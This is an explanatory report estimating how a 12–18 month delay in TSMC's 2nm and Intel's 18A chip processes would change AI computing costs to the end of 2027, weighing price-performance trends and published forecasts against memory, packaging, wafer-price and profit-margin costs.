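# How delays in 2nm and 18A chip production would change the cost of AI computing to the end of 2027

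## Chip processes, production ramps and the measures of compute cost

The cost of AI computing is the price of the calculations used to train an AI model and then to run it for users (inference). Most of this work happens on accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculation. Part of the long fall in cost per calculation has come from new generations of chip manufacturing, called processes. Each new process fits more transistors into the same area and gets more work out of the same power. A cost forecast for the end of 2027 therefore assumes a date by which the newest processes reach full output. The question is how much the forecast would change if that date slipped by 12 to 18 months.

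The main processes are 2nm, from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, and Intel's 18A. TSMC matters more, since Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that it has 85 to 95% of the world's most advanced production capacity. The delay is hypothetical, as TSMC began volume production at 2nm on schedule in late 2025. Intel is also producing 18A chips, though too few of them work for it to earn a normal profit.

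### From wafer to accelerator

A foundry is a company that manufactures chips, for other firms or for its own products. TSMC manufactures only for other firms, while Intel and Samsung do both. The foundry starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across, builds the same circuit on it dozens or hundreds of times, and then cuts it into pieces called dies. In an AI chip, the logic die does the calculating.

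A logic die can process data faster than ordinary memory can supply it. Manufacturers therefore place the die right beside high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies. Connecting the two requires advanced packaging. TSMC's method, CoWoS, mounts logic dies and HBM stacks on a shared base with very dense wiring. The finished package is the accelerator, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU.

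Epoch AI assumes about ten weeks between a finished logic wafer and a shipped accelerator, with a range of 8 to 14 weeks. When packaging fails, the manufacturer loses a working logic die and the memory attached to it. A late 2nm process directly delays only the logic die, while HBM and packaging have their own schedules and shortages.

### What the process names refer to

The numbers in process names like N3 and N2 are labels, not measured lengths. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips* gives TSMC's figures for N2 against N3E, an improved version of N3. For a typical mixed design, N2 fits 1.15 times as many transistors into the same area, whereas shrinking a length from 3 to 2 would fit 2.25 times as many. N2 is also 10 to 15% faster at equal power, or uses 25 to 30% less power at equal speed.

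N3 is TSMC's 3nm generation and N2 is its 2nm generation. A16 is a further version of N2, and the A stands for angstrom, a tenth of a nanometre. Intel's 18A and Samsung's SF2 are the rival processes of the same class. Liang reports in *Intel and Samsung advance 2nm GAA* that both companies trail TSMC in yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work.

Two design changes set this class apart. In a nanosheet (or gate-all-around) transistor, the gate that switches the current surrounds every side of the thin, stacked silicon sheets, so less current leaks when the transistor is off. Backside power delivery moves the power wiring to the underside of the chip, which leaves more room for signal wiring on top and keeps the voltage steadier.

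TSMC is introducing these changes separately, with nanosheets in N2 and backside power in A16, according to its 2025 annual report. Intel introduced both in 18A, so its engineers had to debug two unfamiliar technologies at once. It describes 18A as the first foundry process to combine them in high-volume manufacturing (Intel, 2026).

### The stages of a ramp

A ramp is the period from first volume production to full output at normal cost. A process passes five milestones on the way there, the first before the ramp begins, and a foundry can meet one on time and miss the next.

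The first stage is risk production, in which the foundry runs customers' designs before it has finished qualifying the process, and the customers accept that the wafers may be unusable. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei scheduled risk production of A14, the generation after N2, for 2027 and volume production for 2028. A delay of a few months at this stage may never affect buyers of computing, because the foundry can still make up the time.

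The start of volume production makes the headlines, but the date is imprecise because the industry has no agreed threshold for how many wafers a month, at what yield, count as volume. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei confirmed that N2 had entered high-volume manufacturing in the fourth quarter of 2025 "with good yield", but he gave no figure for the yield.

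The next milestone is the first product on sale. N3 entered volume production in late 2022, and the first phone with an N3 chip, Apple's iPhone 15 Pro, reached shops in September 2023. Either the foundry or its customer can cause a delay at this stage, since a bug in the customer's chip design can hold up the launch even if the factory is ready.

Substantial revenue takes even longer. N2 first appeared in TSMC's revenue breakdown in the second quarter of 2026, at 3% of wafer revenue. N3's longer history shows how gradually revenue can grow. N3 wafers brought in $1.45 billion in the first quarter of 2024, more than a year after volume production began, and $8.0 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI's tabulation of TSMC's disclosures. A process can launch on time and still be late to reach substantial revenue if the foundry adds capacity slowly or customers hold back orders.

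The last milestone is a normal profit margin. A new process lowers a foundry's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, because yields are still low and the expensive new equipment is depreciating. TSMC expected N2 to lower its gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of 2026, and the company's margin fell in the third quarter as 2nm shipments rose, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026). TSMC said in April 2026 that it expected N3 to reach the company's average margin in the second half of that year, more than three and a half years after volume production began.

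That gap somewhat overstates how long N3 stayed expensive to make, because the average it had to reach was also rising, from 62.3% in the last quarter of 2025 to 67.7% two quarters later. Still, a forecaster who assumed N3's costs would be normal once volume production began would have been wrong by years, even with no production delay.

A claim that a chip process is "12 months late" means little unless it names the milestone. A delay to volume production usually delays every later milestone. If volume production starts on time but yields improve slowly, only the revenue and margin milestones slip, and newspapers may never report a delay. Those later milestones matter more than the launch date for the cost of computing at the end of 2027, because they reflect how many chips exist by then and what each one costs to make.

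### Why large dies suffer most from an immature process

Particles and small processing errors leave defects scattered across every wafer. If they fall at random, with an average density of D per square centimetre, then a die of area A collects D × A of them on average. The chance that it collects none is:

yield = exp(−D × A)

Here exp(x) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Because the area is in the exponent, a given defect density reduces the yield of a large die far more than that of a small one. The table compares a phone chip with a single large AI die, on a mature process (0.1 defects per cm²) and on an immature one (0.3).

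| Die | 0.1 defects per cm² | 0.3 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|
| Phone chip, 1 cm² | 90% | 74% |
| AI die, 8 cm² | 45% | 9% |

A wafer costs about the same to process whatever fraction of its dies work, so the cost of each working die rises as yield falls. Moving from the mature process to the immature one makes the phone chip about 22% more expensive and the AI die five times as expensive.

This is a good reason to start a new process with small chips, and Tom's Hardware notes that TSMC normally starts with chips for phones and other consumer products. But for N2, TSMC planned to ramp up phone chips and larger AI and server chips together, in new factories.

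Real accelerators have higher yields than the figure in the bottom right-hand corner of the table. One way to raise the yield is to split the silicon into two dies of 4 cm². Each die then has a yield of 67% on the mature process and 30% on the immature one, and the manufacturer can test the dies separately and package only the good ones together.

The other remedy is to sell imperfect dies. Much of an AI chip consists of identical calculating units, so the seller can switch off the broken ones. The full design of Nvidia's H100, for instance, has 144 such units, of which 132 are active in the standard server version. If a design can survive up to two defects in this way, adding the chances of exactly one defect and exactly two to the formula raises the yield of the 8 cm² die to 95% on the mature process and 57% on the immature one. The cost penalty then falls from fivefold to about 1.7-fold.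 This estimate is optimistic, since a defect in circuitry that the whole chip shares still ruins the die, and every unit switched off reduces performance. Epoch AI takes 50 to 85% as the typical range of die yields on advanced processes, with larger dies towards the bottom.

### Four measures of what computing costs

People use "the cost of compute" for several different quantities, and a late process would not move them all by the same amount.

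Performance per dollar of hardware, or price-performance, is the measure most directly tied to chip manufacturing. It is a chip's speed divided by its purchase price. Speed is usually given in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, where an operation is one step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes the H100 as its benchmark, at about $30,000 and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Each dollar then buys roughly 10¹⁸ operations a year if the chip runs continuously. In the model, better software makes every installed chip more useful, while better hardware lowers the cost only of computing that people have yet to buy, so a delayed process does not affect the existing stock of chips.

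The rental price per chip-hour is what a cloud company charges for an hour's use of one accelerator. A $30,000 chip rented out around the clock for four years has to earn about $0.86 an hour to repay its purchase price. The rest of the rent covers electricity, buildings, networking, staff and profit. In a shortage, customers may also pay a premium to secure a chip, so rents can rise even when hardware prices do not change.

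The cost of a training run of fixed size holds the number of operations constant. Without that condition, the figure would climb simply because AI companies keep choosing to train larger models. It follows from price-performance:

training cost = operations in the run ÷ (performance per dollar × utilisation × lifetime in seconds)

Utilisation is the fraction of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice. At 40% utilisation, the same $30,000 chip performs about 5 × 10²² useful operations over a four-year working life (1.26 × 10⁸ seconds). A run of 10²⁶ operations therefore uses up the working lives of about 1,980 chips, which together cost $59 million.

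A company that wanted the result in 100 days rather than four years would need about 29,000 chips, worth about $870 million. The formula counts only 7% of that amount, the share of the chips' lifetime that the run uses. The $59 million covers only the chips. According to *GATE*, a large cluster also needs cooling, power delivery, fast connections between chips, electricity, maintenance, software and specialist staff.

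The cost of the run is inversely proportional to performance per dollar, so if a chip delivers 20% less performance per dollar than a forecaster assumed, the run costs 25% more, an increase of about $74 million. The same run takes about 69 million chip-hours, so a company that rents its chips pays about $69 million more for each extra dollar of hourly rent per chip.

The last measure is the inference price per million tokens at fixed capability. Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, and most providers charge by the million. "At fixed capability" means that the price is that of the cheapest model that reaches a given score on a given set of tests. The hardware part of this price is the chip's hourly rent divided by the number of tokens it produces in an hour. With illustrative figures of $2 an hour and 1,000 tokens a second, it comes to 56 cents per million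 tokens.

Software can change the token price a great deal without any change to the chip. Developers can get the same answers from a smaller model or, as *GATE* describes, spend more on training once to spend less on every later use. A process delay affects the token price only indirectly, through chip rental prices and the speed of the chips providers have in their data centres by the end of 2027.

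## The case that a late process delays cheaper computing

Most forecasts of computing costs extend a trend. The forecaster measures how fast price-performance has improved and assumes that it will keep improving at that rate until the end of 2027. The calculation doesn't have to include any chip process. But price-performance improves because chip companies keep replacing their accelerators with better ones, and a better accelerator often needs a new process. On this view, if that process is a year late, the whole trend is delayed by a year, and buyers at the end of 2027 get only the price-performance that was forecast for the end of 2026.

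How much this costs them depends on the steepness of the curve and on how much of the improvement really has to wait.

### How fast price-performance has improved

Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36 to 66%. For each quarter, it divides the total performance of the chips sold by what buyers spent on them in constant 2025 dollars, so the chips buyers spent the most on have the most weight. It then fits an exponential curve to the twelve quarterly values. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated in November 2026, still gives 49%.

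Three years is a short time to measure a trend that moves in jumps. Performance per dollar was about 2.5 times as high in the last quarter as in the first, which is growth of 40% a year. The fitted curve is steeper because most of the growth came in the second half of the period, but a forecaster could defend either rate.

Longer series give lower rates than the 2023 to 2025 data. Epoch AI's series on leading GPUs, which prices each chip together with its share of an eight-GPU server and corrects for inflation, gives 37% a year. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a doubling about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or 32% a year. An older Epoch AI study of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 found almost the same pace. The researchers judged a doubling time of less than two years implausible, whereas the rate for 2023 to 2025 implies a doubling every 1.7 years.

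The most thorough estimate outside Epoch comes from MIT. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) fitted exponential curves to the performance and launch prices of 102 Nvidia datacenter GPUs from 2007 to 2025. Speed on 16-bit numbers rose by 62.3% a year and prices by 14.8%, so speed per dollar rose by 40.8%. On 32-bit numbers, speed per dollar rose by 31.3% a year. The annual gain in speed per dollar was two to three percentage points lower for each year's best GPU than for the whole range, because the best GPUs' prices rose faster.

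*To Store or To Regenerate?* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the price of a given 16-bit computing speed falls by 30% a year, so a dollar buys about 43% more speed each year (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43). The paper used this trend to work out when regenerating an AI image becomes cheaper than storing it.

| Estimate | Chips and period | Gain in performance per dollar, a year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, by spending | 24 accelerators, 2023–2025 | 49% |
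| Epoch AI, longer run | AI chips over a longer period | 37% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit | Nvidia datacenter GPUs, 2007–2025 | 41% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 32-bit | Nvidia datacenter GPUs, 2007–2025 | 31% |
| Zheng and colleagues, 16-bit | Datacenter GPUs over several generations | 43% |
| Zheng and colleagues, lowest precision | Datacenter GPUs over several generations | 69% |

The widest gap comes from number format. Chips process shorter, less precise numbers faster, and halving the length roughly doubles the speed. The 69% in the last row includes the full gain from each switch to a shorter format. Epoch AI's 49% does not, because Epoch multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers, so doubling the speed by halving the length leaves the result unchanged. Common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch thinks most of the easy gains from this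 source are gone, which makes 69% a poor guide to 2027.

The choice of price has a fairly small effect on the estimates. Del Sozzo and colleagues used launch prices without adjusting for inflation, while Epoch used estimates of what buyers actually paid and adjusted them for inflation. Without that adjustment, Epoch's 49% drops to 45%, only four points above the MIT figure. For chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, Epoch counts what the two companies pay their suppliers, so those chips look cheaper than they would to an outside buyer.

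The remaining difference comes mostly from the period measured. The years 2023 to 2025 contain a single changeover, from Nvidia's Hopper generation (the H100 and its relatives) to Blackwell, so the rate depends heavily on the start and end dates chosen. For a forecast two years ahead, 37% seems the safer central figure and 49% a reasonable high one.

### The cost of moving the curve

Call today's performance per dollar P and its yearly growth rate g. After t years on schedule, a dollar buys P × (1 + g)^t. If everything arrives d years late, it buys P × (1 + g)^(t − d) instead. The cost of a calculation is the inverse of performance per dollar, so dividing the late cost by the punctual one gives:

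cost ratio = (1 + g)^delay

The delay in this formula is measured in years. The forecast date t does not appear in it, so computing is more expensive by the same proportion at the end of 2027 as at any later date, as long as the industry does not catch up.

| Yearly improvement | 12 months late | 18 months late |
|---|---|---|
| 37% | 1.37 | 1.60 |
| 49% | 1.49 | 1.82 |

With a delay, a training run that a forecaster expected to use $59 million worth of chip lifetime would use between $81 million and $107 million. An 18-month delay would multiply the cost by 1.59 at the low end of Epoch's interval, 36% a year, and by 2.14 at the high end, 66% a year, so uncertainty about the trend matters about as much as the length of the delay.

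The formula makes the strong assumption that every gain depends on the new process. It therefore excludes better circuit layouts for the old process, faster memory and price cuts during the delay. Any of these would lower the ratio, so the table gives an upper limit, and only for this one mechanism on a smooth trend. A chip shortage could also raise prices, but the formula does not include that effect.

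The ceiling in the table also applies only to the cost of peak arithmetic, which the trend estimates measure. Inference can depend more on how quickly a chip moves data. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the capacity of the world's AI chips for agentic inference (running models that work through long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their computing power grew 2.6-fold. Buyers of inference may therefore lose more from a late chip generation than the table suggests.

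### What N2, A16 and 18A offer

A late process can hold back the whole trend toward cheaper computing only if process improvements account for most of that trend. The foundries' own figures allow a rough check.

| Process | Compared with | Speed | Power at equal speed | Transistors in the same area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N2 | N3E | 10–15% faster at equal power | 25–30% less | 1.15 times |
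| TSMC A16 | N2P | 8–10% faster at equal voltage | 15–20% less | up to 1.10 times |
| Intel 18A | Intel 3 | up to 15% more per watt | not given separately | up to 1.3 times |

N2P is an improved version of N2, and Intel 3 is the process before 18A. Each row has a different baseline, so readers cannot use the table to rank TSMC against Intel.

Moving a design from N3E to N2 lets a die of the same area do about 26 to 32% more work, because the gains in density and speed multiply. The die also draws about 15% more power because it has more transistors. The gain in work is smaller than one year of the trend, which is 37%, even before accounting for the higher price of an N2 wafer. By the same arithmetic, going from N2P to A16 adds another 19 to 21%. These gains are useful but too small to sustain the trend alone. Chip designers have to find the rest elsewhere, and some of those other improvements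 do not need the new process.

A chip that uses less power costs less to run, but the direct saving is small. A current accelerator draws around 1,000 watts at full load. If cooling and power delivery add 40% and electricity costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the values Zheng and colleagues use for data centres, the chip's electricity costs about 11 cents an hour. Cutting that by 25 to 30% saves roughly 3 cents an hour, compared with the 86 cents an hour needed to repay a $30,000 chip. The actual saving would be smaller, because the memory in the package does not become more efficient when the logic die does.

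The power saving is worth much more to a company that cannot get more electricity. If each calculation takes 25 to 30% less power, a site with a fixed supply can do 33 to 43% more calculations, which spreads the cost of the building, cooling plant and grid connection over more work. If the process is late, the company loses this gain unless better chips on the old process make up the difference. Epoch AI finds that leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year and that their performance per dollar improves at nearly the same rate, so the power needed per dollar of chips has stayed about the same.

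### What published forecasts assume

The most detailed public forecast of AI computing to the end of 2027 is part of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expected the world's stock of AI computing to grow 2.25-fold a year and reach the equivalent of 100 million H100s by December 2027. This growth combines a 1.35-fold yearly improvement in chip performance per unit of silicon area, extrapolated from an earlier Epoch trend, with a 1.65-fold yearly increase in the area of AI silicon that factories produce.

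Dean takes the process-led view of Nvidia's Rubin GPU. He expected it to be about 2.4 times as fast as the Blackwell B200, and attributed this to a die 1.2 times as large, a 1.7-fold gain from the move from TSMC's N4 process to N3, and a 1.1-fold gain from everything else. Apart from the larger die, nearly all of the improvement in his account comes from the process. This 1.7-fold gain is far larger than TSMC's own figures suggest for the step from N3E to N2.

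For the second part, Dean treated packaging and HBM as the bottlenecks. He assumed raw capacity for both would double each year, then lowered the growth rate because newer packages and taller memory stacks are harder to make. Wafer supply did not limit his forecast, because AI chips had used at most 3% of TSMC's N5 and N3 output in 2023 and he expected them to need no more than about 40% by 2027.

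Dean projected that the total cost of owning one H100's worth of computing would be $25,000 in 2025, $20,000 in 2026 and $15,000 in 2027. Under the shift formula, delaying these cost reductions by 12 months would raise the 2027 figure by a third, to $20,000. An 18-month delay would raise it by about half, to about $22,400. Buyers would face the higher cost quickly, because 60 million of the 100 million H100-equivalents in the 2027 stock are chips made that year.

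2nm does not account for that increase. Dean forecasts that Rubin will enter mass production in late 2026 on N3, which was already in volume production when he wrote. A late N2 would therefore not delay the main chip behind his 2027 numbers. Because the forecast dates Rubin's production, a reader can test how a delay to N3 would change it, but not a delay to N2.

Epoch's *GATE* model has no dated step at all. Its hardware efficiency H, the computing that a dollar of new hardware buys, grows according to:

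growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × R^λ

R is spending on hardware research and development. The exponent λ sets how strongly progress responds to that spending, φ sets whether progress gets harder or easier as hardware improves, and θ is the general productivity of research. A further factor slows growth as the hardware level, H, nears its physical limit. In this equation, research spending therefore improves hardware continuously, with no wait for a factory. A user could approximate a late process by lowering θ for a year or so, but the equation has no variable for the delay itself.

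The model does assume that the cost of adding computing capacity rises more than proportionally with the speed of expansion, partly because a chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production. This limits how many chips the world can add but does not affect when better ones arrive. In the model's documentation, Epoch AI describes such outputs as conditional forecasts that depend on the chosen parameters, not as its own predictions.

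Other projections treat hardware in much the same way. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the performance of the largest machines has risen 2.5-fold a year, with owners installing 1.6 times as many chips each year and each chip being 1.6 times as fast. If the faster chips came a year late while the number of chips kept growing, the leading machine would have about 63% of its projected performance. Epoch AI's forecast of how many large AI models companies will train has conservative, median and aggressive scenarios, which assume different levels of investment but the same path for hardware price-performance. The differences between the scenarios therefore don't account for late chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* draws heavily on Dean's projections and shares much of their reasoning. Published forecasts that agree about 2027 may do so because they rely on the same earlier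 work.

None of these projections has a separate term for a late process ramp, so readers who want to estimate a delay's effect have to add it themselves. The shift formula is the simplest way to do this.

### Blackwell as a test

Price-performance improved faster when buyers moved from one generation of chips, Hopper, to the next, Blackwell. Epoch AI finds that it grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, while buyers spent most of their money on Hopper, then roughly doubled per year as Blackwell took over. Average price-performance across all purchases was 23% better in 2024 than in 2023, and 91% better in 2025 than in 2024. The table, calculated from Epoch's figures for each chip, shows the changeover by quarter.

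| Quarter | Blackwell's share of spending | Average performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 Q3 | 0% | 1.03 |
| 2024 Q4 | 20% | 1.29 |
| 2025 Q1 | 47% | 1.60 |
| 2025 Q2 | 60% | 1.96 |
| 2025 Q3 | 72% | 2.27 |
| 2025 Q4 | 79% | 2.32 |

This supports half of the argument. Computing became cheaper only when a new generation of chips arrived, but that did not require a new generation of processes, since Blackwell stayed within the same TSMC process family as Hopper.

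Blackwell was itself late. In August 2024, *Nvidia’s upcoming AI chips reportedly face delay of 3 months or more* (Wong, 2024) relayed a report that design flaws would delay the chips. Later that month, Nvidia confirmed that it had changed a mask, one of the templates a foundry uses to print a circuit on the wafer, because too few of the chips worked. It also had to make some low-yielding Blackwell chips to meet demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia addresses significant Blackwell yield issues, production ramps in Q4* (2024). Fortune (2024) noted that Nvidia would still begin shipping in the second half of the year, as planned, but late in that period.

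Buyers took more Hopper chips in the meantime. The Next Platform (2024) reported that Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, expected Hopper shipments to rise in the second half of the fiscal year. She also said that supply had improved, according to CRN's *Nvidia: Blackwell GPU Production Expected To Ramp Up In Q4*. Epoch's estimates are consistent with her account. They show spending on the H100 and H200 rising from $18.9 billion in the second quarter of 2024 to $23.0 billion in the third, then slipping to $19.6 billion as the first Blackwell chips, worth $7.7 billion, arrived.

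H100 rental prices did not jump when news of the delay broke in August 2024. Latent Space's *$2 H100s* reports that renting an H100 cost more than $4.70 an hour for most of 2023 and about $2.85 at the start of 2024. By that August, customers could find small lots for $1 to $2 an hour as more providers came online. Purchase prices are harder to judge. Epoch's figures for the H100 fall from $30,000 in 2023 to $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025, but they include only one price per year, so they would not show a brief rise during the delay.

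The delay made buyers wait longer for an improvement in performance per dollar. In late 2024, a dollar spent on the H100 bought about half the performance of a dollar spent on Blackwell's GB200. If every row of the table had come one quarter earlier without the delay, buyers in the last quarter of 2024 would have had the following quarter's 1.60 instead of 1.29. On that assumption, the delay made their computing 24% more expensive. By the third quarter of 2025, the same lag made it about 2% more expensive.

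The smooth formula does not show this pattern because, at 49% a year, it gives a cost increase of about 10% for a three-month delay at any date. With real chip generations, the increase is well above 10% during the changeover and small once the changeover is nearly complete. A 12-month lag in the same table would have made computing 80% more expensive in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 49% from the formula. The formula's ceiling therefore holds for the average over many dates but can be exceeded on a particular date.

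Blackwell's delay was mild because it came from the chip, not the process, so Nvidia could turn to a plentiful older product on a mature production line. It was also short. An analyst quoted by Fierce Sensors at the time expected a slip of one quarter to do little harm, because Nvidia would keep selling Hopper, but thought a second slip might matter more. A delay of 12 to 18 months would be four to six times as long as that first slip. Its effect at the end of 2027 would depend on how much of that year's spending would otherwise have moved to 2nm-class chips. If most buyers were not going to switch until 2028, the formula would greatly overstate their loss in 2027.

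## The case that memory, packaging, profit margins and software matter more

The shift formula assumes that computing gets cheaper only as fast as new factories allow. People who doubt that a foundry delay matters much point out that logic dies are a small share of what a buyer pays. They add that Nvidia's designers made a large gain between Hopper and Blackwell on an old process, and that software has cut the price of AI answers much faster than chips have.

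### What a B200 costs to make

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks down the production cost of one Blackwell GPU. Nvidia sells the chip for $30,000 to $40,000, and the last column of the table uses the midpoint.

| Item | Cost | Share of production cost | Share of a $35,000 price |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM (192 GB) | $2,900 | 45% | 8.3% |
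| Packaging | $1,100 | 17% | 3.1% |
| Losses when packaging fails | $1,000 | 16% | 2.9% |
| Two logic dies | $900 | 14% | 2.6% |
| Circuit board, power parts, assembly and testing | about $500 | 8% | 1.4% |
| Total | $6,400 | 100% | 18% |

Epoch AI bases its estimate of logic cost on a wafer price of $17,000 on TSMC's 4NP process, a yield of about 60%, and two dies of roughly 800 mm² in each chip. About 64 dies of that size fit on a wafer and 38 of them work, so each good die costs about $450.

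Packaging losses are much less certain, ranging from $420 to $1,700. Epoch assumes that between 65% and 95% of packages succeed. Raising the success rate from 80% to 95% would save about $750 a chip, nearly as much as both dies cost.

As with the B200, memory takes the largest share of component spending across the AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Epoch AI estimates that this share rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while logic's fell from 14% to 13% and packaging's from 19% to 15%. Even with every cost set at the extreme that most weakens the claim that memory matters more, memory's share at the end of 2025 is 54% and logic's is at most 19%. Total spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

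### From the wafer price to the chip price

If wafers became 20% more expensive, the two dies in a B200 would cost $180 more. If the seller passed on the full increase, it would add 0.5% to the $35,000 price. Some of the more expensive dies would end up in failed packages, and counting those would raise the increase to about $230, or 0.7%.

Nvidia could also try to keep its percentage margin. Its price would then rise by 2.8%, in line with its total production cost, and the buyer would pay about $980 more for a $180 increase in that cost. A price rise of 0.5% to 3% is far smaller than the 37% to 82% that the shift formula gives.

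TSMC doesn't publish wafer prices, and the reported ones conflict. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) relays two sets of prices. Both put an N2 wafer at about $30,000, but one puts an N3 wafer at $20,000 and the other at $25,000 to $27,000. The lower N3 price looks closer to the truth for 2025. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists TSMC's quarterly N3 revenue and estimates of N3 wafer shipments from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Dividing revenue by shipments gives $20,800 to $22,700 a wafer.

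N3 has become more expensive since then. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes Up to 15% 3nm Price Hike in 2H26* (May 2026) relayed a report of increases of up to 15% in the second half of the year and another 5 to 10% in 2027. The full 15% would raise the price of an N3 wafer to between $24,000 and $26,000, leaving N2 15 to 25% more expensive than N3. Shilov's *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (2026) reports that customers who want more AI chips than they originally ordered may have to pay a further 10 to 15% in 2027. A table of rumoured prices in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes* lists A16 at $45,000.

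These prices strengthen the sceptics' case beyond what the cost shares alone show. N2 fits only 1.15 times as many transistors as N3E in the same area, and its wafers cost 15 to 25% more, so each transistor costs the same or up to 9% more, even at equal yield. Unlike earlier new processes, N2 apparently doesn't make transistors cheaper. A designer who has to stay on N3 because N2 is late saves money on silicon, about $260 for a pair of B200-sized dies at 60% yield.

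### Memory prices in 2026

Memory prices have risen much more than wafer prices. Late in 2025, Samsung and SK hynix, the two largest makers of HBM, raised the price of the HBM3E generation by nearly 20% for 2026, according to TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix Reportedly Plan ~20% HBM3E Price Hike for 2026* (2025). The increases forecast for DRAM, the ordinary memory in servers and PCs, were much larger. SemiMedia's *AI demand drives memory supply crunch, TrendForce lifts early 2026 price outlook* (2026) reported that TrendForce expected DRAM contract prices to rise 90 to 95% in the first quarter. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) projected a further rise of 58 to 63% in the second, which would roughly triple prices in half a year.

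HBM prices lagged because suppliers set them once a year. According to TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026), HBM and ordinary DRAM compete for the same factory capacity, and from the first quarter of 2026 a wafer of server DRAM earned its maker more than a wafer of HBM. Suppliers could therefore threaten to make less HBM unless buyers paid more, and so the price increase spread to HBM. TrendForce expects HBM to take 30% of DRAM wafers at the end of 2027 while supplying 13% of the bits, which means that a bit of HBM needs nearly three times as much wafer as a bit of ordinary DRAM.

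TrendForce forecasts that the average price of HBM will rise 121%, from $1.74 a gigabit in 2026 to $3.84 in 2027 (about $14 to $31 a gigabyte), according to the Korean news report by 권 (2026), *삼성전자 HBM, 내년 '1위' 올라서나…10월 가격 협상도 주도*.

Part of that increase comes from buyers moving to HBM4, a faster and more expensive generation (快科技, *三星HBM4报价超前代3倍*, 2026). The Chinese report puts the current price of HBM3E at about $1.50 a gigabit. TrendForce expects HBM3E to cost $2.30 to $2.50 a gigabit in 2027, a like-for-like rise of 53 to 67%.

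The next table applies these changes to the B200, leaving out packaging losses, which would add about a quarter to each row.

| Change | Extra production cost | Price rise if Nvidia adds only the extra cost | Price rise if Nvidia keeps its percentage margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer 20% dearer | $180 | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| Logic yield of 30% instead of 60% | $900 | 2.6% | 14% |
| HBM3E 60% dearer | $1,740 | 5.0% | 27% |
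| HBM 121% dearer | $3,500 | 10% | 55% |

Even if a foundry's yield halved, which would be a serious failure, the added cost would be less than the expected rise in the price of the same memory.

The gap between memory and processor die costs should be wider for 2027 chips, which carry more memory than a B200. The investment bank Cantor heard at an industry event that SK hynix would charge Nvidia $32 a gigabyte for HBM4, Broadcom $36 and AMD $40 (박 (2026), *“HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다*). At $32, the 288 GB in a chip like Nvidia's B300 would cost about $9,200, more than a whole B200 costs to make, while two large dies from an N2 wafer would cost about $1,600 at 60% yield. SK hynix has since agreed its 2027 prices and volumes with its main customers but hasn't published them (박 (2026), *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"*).

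### Profit margins

More than four-fifths of the $35,000 is Nvidia's gross margin on the chip. The company's overall gross margin is lower because it sells most Blackwell chips inside servers and racks whose other parts probably earn less. That overall margin was 74.8% in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Nvidia also has to pay for research, staff and taxes out of its gross margin, but it still kept $65.3 billion, or 56%, of its $115.8 billion in revenue as net income.

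Small changes in such a margin have a large effect on the price buyers pay. A chip that costs $6,400 to make sells for $32,000 at a margin of 80% and for $25,600 at 75%. The $6,400 difference equals the cost of seven pairs of logic dies.

Nvidia's suppliers have large margins too. SK hynix reported an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, a company-wide margin of 80%. Much of what Nvidia pays for memory is therefore profit for its suppliers, and that profit could shrink quickly if memory became plentiful.

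Google's TPUs give a rough idea of how much Nvidia's margin adds to the cost of AI computing. Epoch AI rates the TPU v6e at 5.88 times the H100's performance per dollar, and Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell model, at 2.33 times. Google pays its suppliers' margins but not Nvidia's, which probably explains much of the gap. The rest comes from differences between the chips, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the margin.

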